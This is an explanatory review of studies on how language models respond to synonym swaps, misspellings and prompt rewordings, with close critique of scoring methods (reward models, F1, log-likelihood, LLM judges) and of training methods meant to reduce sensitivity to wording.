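TextFooler and the attacks that followed it stop when the victim model's label changes. A free-text answer, such as a two-sentence reply to "What is the meaning of Veronica in English?", has no label. After a word substitution, the answer might become wrong or less complete, take a different form, such as a list instead of a sentence, or give the same correct information in other words. An exact-match scorer can count all of these changes as errors, so the measured damage depends on the scorer as well as the model.

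### A reward model as the judge

A second model can grade the text. In *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) did this with a method they call TREvaL. It uses a reward model, which is trained on human choices between pairs of answers to give higher scores to the kind of answer people prefer.

The researchers took 1,000 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. To avoid questions with a single short answer, they ranked the candidates by the length of the answers from one model, Beaver-7B. A program then replaced words with synonyms, swapped nearby words or misspelled words, changing 10%, 20% or 33% of the sentence. It chose the words at random and did not search for the most damaging changes, so the results show how models cope with careless typing rather than with an attacker.

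The table gives the average reward for each of the seven models, on unaltered questions and at the strongest setting. Alpaca-7B is a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, and Beaver-7B is Alpaca trained further on human preferences.

| Model | Unaltered | Synonyms | Swapped words | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 22.6 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 15.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | 37.2 | 35.2 | 33.7 | 27.7 |
| Beaver-7B | 43.2 | 40.3 | 38.4 | 28.4 |
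| Llama2-7B | 50.2 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 44.6 |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 60.8 | 59.3 | 58.8 | 48.2 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 62.5 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 45.5 |
| Llama2-chat-70B | 63.6 | 61.9 | 62.4 | 49.9 |

Synonyms lowered the reward by 2.5% to 6.7% at this setting and by less than 1% at the weakest setting. Misspellings lowered it by 11% to 34%. In searched attacks on GPT-4, however, synonym swaps did more harm than typos.

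The misspelling and synonym settings aren't equivalent, though. In one published example, the strongest misspelling setting altered six of the eight words in the Veronica question, turning "what" into "wuhitatf". The strongest synonym setting changed one word, replacing "of" with a colon, which isn't a synonym. The weakest synonym setting changed nothing. Some of the small losses from synonym substitution may therefore come from questions that barely changed.

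#### What the reward model can misjudge

The reward model scored each answer together with the altered question, so a lower reward may mean either that the answer got worse or that it looked like a poorer match for a garbled question.

In the Veronica example, when the question became "what is the meaning that veronica in english?", Beaver-7B still answered that Veronica is a female name of Latin origin meaning "true image". The new answer left out a doubtful remark about short forms of the name, but the reward fell from 42.3 to 31.9, a loss of 24.6%. With the colon in the question, the reward was 42.4, slightly above the original, although the answer now wrongly called Veronica a variant of Virginia. Scoring both answers against the original question would remove one source of error, but the reward model could still miss false statements.

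The percentages are also hard to compare across models. A reward model learns which of two answers is better, so its scale has no natural zero. Adding 30 points to every score would leave every ranking unchanged but make all the percentage losses smaller. Synonyms lowered the scores of both Llama-7B and Llama2-chat-70B by 2.7%, but that was 0.6 points for Llama-7B and 1.7 points for Llama2-chat-70B.

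This affects the conclusion that Wang, Ma and colleagues found most surprising, that fine-tuning makes models less robust. The loss from synonyms did grow with fine-tuning, from 0.6 points for Llama-7B to 2.0 for Alpaca and 2.9 for Beaver. But Llama-7B's answers had the lowest reward before the substitutions, so their reward had less room to fall. Fine-tuning did not increase the loss from synonyms for Llama2-7B, which lost 1.7 points, compared with 1.5 for its chat version.

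### When a correct answer scores as wrong

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scoring itself makes models look sensitive to wording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice science tests, and the other three consist of questions about stories, mathematics problems and short factual questions.

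GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. The templates differ in the wording of the instruction, the labels on the options and the requested answer format, but the questions stayed the same.

The experimenters then scored the results in two ways. The first used the usual automatic rules. For multiple-choice questions, they used log-likelihood scoring, which treats the answer with the highest probability under the model as its choice. For the story questions, they used F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The second way used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge, given the question, whether the model's written answer matched the reference answer.

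#### "Fifty years" and "50 years"

Suppose the reference answer to a story question is "50 years" and the model answers "Fifty years". The F1 scorer ignores capital letters, so it finds one shared word, "years". Half of the words in the model's answer match, and half of the words in the reference do, which gives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 + 0.5} = 0.5$$

The correct answer gets half marks, the same score that the wrong answer "40 years" would get. If another template leads the model to write "He waited fifty years", one word in four matches and the score drops to 0.33. The templates would then appear to affect the model's understanding when they only affected the length of its answer.

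Log-likelihood scoring can fail in a similar way. Under one template, the model should reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, and other templates number the options instead of lettering them. If the scorer compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the first word, it is comparing replies that don't follow the format in the prompt. The label probabilities in AdvGLUE++ had the same weakness.

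#### What changed with a model as judge

The difference was largest for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, one of the science tests. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Guessing among four options would get 25%. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

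The judge also made the ranking of the models more consistent across templates. The next table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from different templates. A value of 1 means that the models rank in the same order under every template, and 0 means that the rankings are uncorrelated on average.

| Benchmark | Automatic rules | Judge, same models | Judge, all available models |
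|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | – | – | 0.81 |

The first two columns give the fairest comparison. On the three multiple-choice tests, the automatic rules covered only the four open models, and adding three proprietary models makes a stable ranking easier to obtain if they are clearly better or worse than the others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation among the four open models was only 0.50 even with the judge, so their order still depended considerably on the template.

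The automatic scorer for MATH simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent answers. Results on MATH were stable even without the judge, which suggests that a good set of rules can score answers as well as a judge can. The age of the models doesn't explain the stability, because the older Llama-2-7B also became more stable under the judge. Its standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

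Gemini 2.0 Flash was both the judge and one of the models tested, but there is no sign that this raised its own score. When GPT-4o-mini judged the ARC-Challenge answers instead, Gemini's score was slightly higher.

#### The people who checked the answers

Three students also marked 3,600 answers, from 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the majority verdict was the same for every template. The other 27% got a correct answer under some templates and an incorrect one under others, and on GPQA Diamond that share was 48%. Hua and colleagues nonetheless treat the 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact.

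A stable average can hide changes like these. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 8 out of ten correctly with one template, and questions 3 to 10 with another. Both templates score 80%, but four of the ten answers depend on the template. The stable average is enough for comparing models, but the changes matter to someone who asks a single question.

Some of the disagreement may come from the marking or the design. The students agreed least about the story questions, and the MATH templates also changed the worked examples. But the models ran without random sampling, so variation between repeated answers should not be a major cause.

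### Why this doesn't dispose of the attacks

The 12 templates are ordinary rewordings, while PromptRobust's search kept the wording that did the most harm. A model can be stable across 12 reasonable prompts and still fail on a rare wording that a search would find. Hua and colleagues also left the samples untouched, so their experiment doesn't test attacks on reviews or question pairs.

There is reason to rescore some attack results. A strict scorer can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, so a search guided by that scorer can favor wording that disrupts the format even if the model still gets the task right. This could explain GPT-4's near-zero scores in PromptRobust. A judge reading the stored answers could separate wrong answers from correct ones in the wrong format, without a new search.

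Strict scoring can also measure a real failure. In an example from Alkaeed (2026), *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, the prompt asks for a diagnosis in JSON, a structured data format, under the key "answer". When the vocabulary changes, the model still makes the right diagnosis but puts it under "My answer is". A doctor could still read this, but a hospital program that looks for "answer" would not find the diagnosis.

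The wider results in that paper are weak evidence about medical judgement. Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam benchmark. The rate of valid responses fell from 98–99% on the original questions to about 96% after word changes and 93–95% after changes to sentence structure. Alkaeed calls these figures accuracy in the conclusion, but the formula counts "valid responses". Since 99% accuracy would be remarkably high for GPT-3.5 on such questions, the rate may count usable replies rather than correct ones.

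Some of the word changes also weren't synonyms. The program correctly replaced "fever" with "pyrexia", but it replaced "auscultation", a procedure, with "stethoscope", an instrument. Two of the medical models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, are based on BERT and don't ordinarily write answers. The paper dates from 2026, but its models are several generations old.

### Rewordings that raise some scores and lower others

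In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) changed the samples and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. They used five kinds of paraphrase: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, and African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the paraphrases, and automatic filters checked that each followed the instructions, kept the meaning and sounded natural. If no version passed, the original sample stayed in the test.

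They tested nine open models with up to 12 billion parameters on eight subjects from MMLU and on BBQ, a test of social bias. Averaged over all five kinds, accuracy changed by less than 1.2% of the original score on BBQ and less than 2.3% on MMLU. Larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out in these averages. For example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ rose by 1.9% with the formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms, but fell by only 0.1% overall.

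The differences were larger within single subjects. Gemma3-12B lost nearly 12% of its score on abstract algebra after a change of voice and gained 5.6% on econometrics after synonyms were substituted. These percentages are relative to the original scores, and the question sets are small. MMLU has 100 test questions in abstract algebra, so if the model originally got 50 right, a 12% loss is six questions. With nine models, five kinds of paraphrase and many subjects, a few changes of this size could occur by chance.

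Some of the synonym paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of the question. When people checked paraphrases of part of BBQ, they agreed poorly on the synonym versions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.16 to 0.23 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They had rejected about a third of the synonym paraphrases that the filter accepted, and the model could reasonably have changed its answer to those.

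#### Looking for the worst of ten paraphrases

RobustAlpacaEval, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes closer to an attack. It has 100 user requests, each with ten paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and people checked. A judge compares the model's response with a reference response, and the benchmark measures how often the model wins with the best and the worst wording of each request.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.4% with the worst. The larger model was no more consistent than the smaller one. The standard deviation across prompts was 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

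The gap between the best and worst of several answers comes partly from picking out the extremes. If wording had no effect and each of 11 responses to a request had an independent 30% chance of winning, at least one would win for 98% of requests and all 11 would win for almost none, a gap of about 98 points. The real gap is much smaller, so responses to the same request tend to be similar in quality. Experimenters could measure how much the wording adds by collecting 11 responses to the same unaltered request and comparing their gap with the gap for reworded requests.

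Sadrieh also measured how much the best and worst templates vary from one example to the next. The global gap is the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst scores on each example, averaged over the examples. The measure is one minus the ratio of the global gap to the local gap, which gives the share of the variation that a fixed ranking of templates can't explain.

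For the two templates above that both scored 80%, the global gap is zero and the local gap is 0.4, so the share is 100%. Across 11 test tasks and four models, Sadrieh found an average share of 54%. For the Qwen models, the share fell from 66% at 0.6 billion parameters to 41% at 8 billion. A high share makes it harder to fix the problem by choosing one good template, because that template will work badly for some examples.

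### Training a model to ignore the wording

If no template works best for every example, an alternative is to train the model on many wordings. Fine-tuning on altered texts made LLaMA harder to attack but less accurate. Two later methods are meant to reduce sensitivity to ordinary paraphrases without lowering accuracy.

#### Paraphrases made of numbers

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, propose Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP). They started from the observation that the paraphrase that led to the worst response from Llama-2-13B-chat tended to lie further from the original request in the model's internal representation. This distance correlated modestly (0.36) with the loss in quality.

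LAP therefore trains on artificial changes to the representation, with no need to write any sentences. Each round has two parts. First, with the model's weights fixed, the algorithm looks for the largest change $\delta$ that it can add at one layer while keeping the model almost as good at predicting the desired response:

$$\max_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_{\delta} - J_0| \le \varepsilon$$

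Here $J_0$ is the model's prediction error on the desired response without the change, $J_{\delta}$ is the error with it, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted difference. The algorithm then holds $\delta$ fixed and adjusts the model's weights to reduce $J_{\delta}$.

The limit on the error serves as an indirect check on meaning, since a fair paraphrase shouldn't make the right response much harder to predict. But nobody can read $\delta$ to see whether it corresponds to a paraphrase. The limit may also exclude the most useful training cases, which are fair paraphrases that the model handles badly.

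The next table gives win rates in per cent against GPT-4's responses on Cao and colleagues' benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. "Augmentation" adds written paraphrases to the training data. "Consistency" trains the model to respond similarly to different wordings of the same prompt. "Older latent training" changes the representation without LAP's limit on the error.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, worst | Llama-3-8B, average | Mistral-7B, worst | Mistral-7B, average |
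|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 15.39 | 0.01 | 12.62 |
| Augmentation | 1.77 | 13.75 | 1.64 | 12.38 |
| Consistency | 3.09 | 11.64 | 1.00 | 10.50 |
| Older latent training | 2.04 | 14.98 | 1.38 | 12.06 |
| LAP | 1.99 | 15.48 | 1.59 | 14.05 |

LAP has the highest average score for both models, though for Llama-3-8B it beats ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.1 points. It doesn't have the highest worst-case score for either model. For Llama-3-8B, the gap between the best and worst wordings grew from 45.8 to 47.8 points, because LAP raised the best-case score more than the worst-case score.

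These differences may also be too small to measure reliably on 100 requests. Fu and Barez report a worst-case score of 1.99% for LAP in the main comparison, but 4.98% in a separate experiment on the same base model. That three-point difference is over five times LAP's gain over ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-2-13B, LAP raised the worst-case score from 0.04% to 4.01%, but that test used only 40 requests.

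#### Wordings that pull the weights in different directions

Sadrieh's method works on the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. When the same example appears in several wordings, each wording produces its own gradient, and ordinary training averages them. On Llama3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs for 57% of the weights. Averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth.

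The 57% is lower than chance would predict. If the gradients' directions were completely random, at least two of three wordings would disagree for 75% of the weights, and more wordings would raise that figure. The gradients' average cosine similarity of 0.54 also indicates that they agreed more than random directions would.

Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, reduces the remaining conflict in three steps:

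1. For each wording, set the smallest 20% of the gradient values to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining values and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average only the values with that sign.

Suppose three wordings give one weight the values 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1, and none is small enough for the first step to remove. Ordinary training would use their average, 0.2. Prompt-TIES discards the negative value and averages the other two, giving 0.35. The Prompt-DARE variant removes values at random in the first step and enlarges the rest to compensate.

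Sadrieh trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with different tasks. According to the thesis's abstract, the two methods nearly halved the variance across wordings of the same example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. This result applies only to the two smallest models, which have 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained the 8-billion-parameter models with LoRA instead and doesn't claim the same benefit for them. Simply training on more wordings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance.

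The main score was Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, in order but with gaps allowed. It can penalise a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, just as F1 does with "Fifty years". Some of the reduction in variance could therefore come from more uniform wording rather than from answers being correct more often.

Sadrieh chose Rouge-L over log-likelihood scoring because log-likelihood scoring can hide sensitivity. The right option can stay slightly more probable than the others even when the answer the model would write changes completely. Hua and colleagues found that log-likelihood scoring exaggerates sensitivity. Both can be right, because the method misses changes in the written answer if the candidate answers suit every template, and creates false changes if a template asks for a format that the candidates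 don't match. Having a judge model or a person read the written answers from Sadrieh's models would show how much of the improvement is real.

### Maths word problems

Mathematics avoids part of the scoring problem, because a program can compare the final number with the correct one however the model words its explanation. The test of validity is also clearer, since an altered problem is valid if it still has the same solution.

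*MathAttack* (2023) applies word substitution to school-level math problems. The attack first identifies a problem's logical entities, the parts that carry its mathematical logic, and then changes only the other words. An invented example is "Tom has five apples and gives away two. How many are left?" Changing "five" would change the answer, so an attack must leave it alone. Changing "gives away" to "hands out" keeps the answer the same, but changing it to "receives" turns the subtraction into an addition, so protecting only names and numbers would not be enough.

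*MathAttack* presents its method as effective against the mathematical ability of language models, but later evidence suggests that the effect doesn't carry over to every model. *Adversarial Math Word Problem Generation* (2024) tests seven models on 300 rephrased problems from the GSM8K and MultiArith collections. The rephrasing caused errors in four models, and some models became more accurate. This is consistent with the weak transfer of BERT-Attack's film reviews.

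Both maths experiments predate the spread of reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Such a model might recover from an odd synonym by restating the problem in plainer words. It might also misread the synonym once and base every later step on the mistake. Searching for effective substitutions would take a lot of computation, because each candidate word would require a complete solution rather than the probability of a single label. The experimenters would also have to count solutions cut off by the length limit separately from wrong ones.
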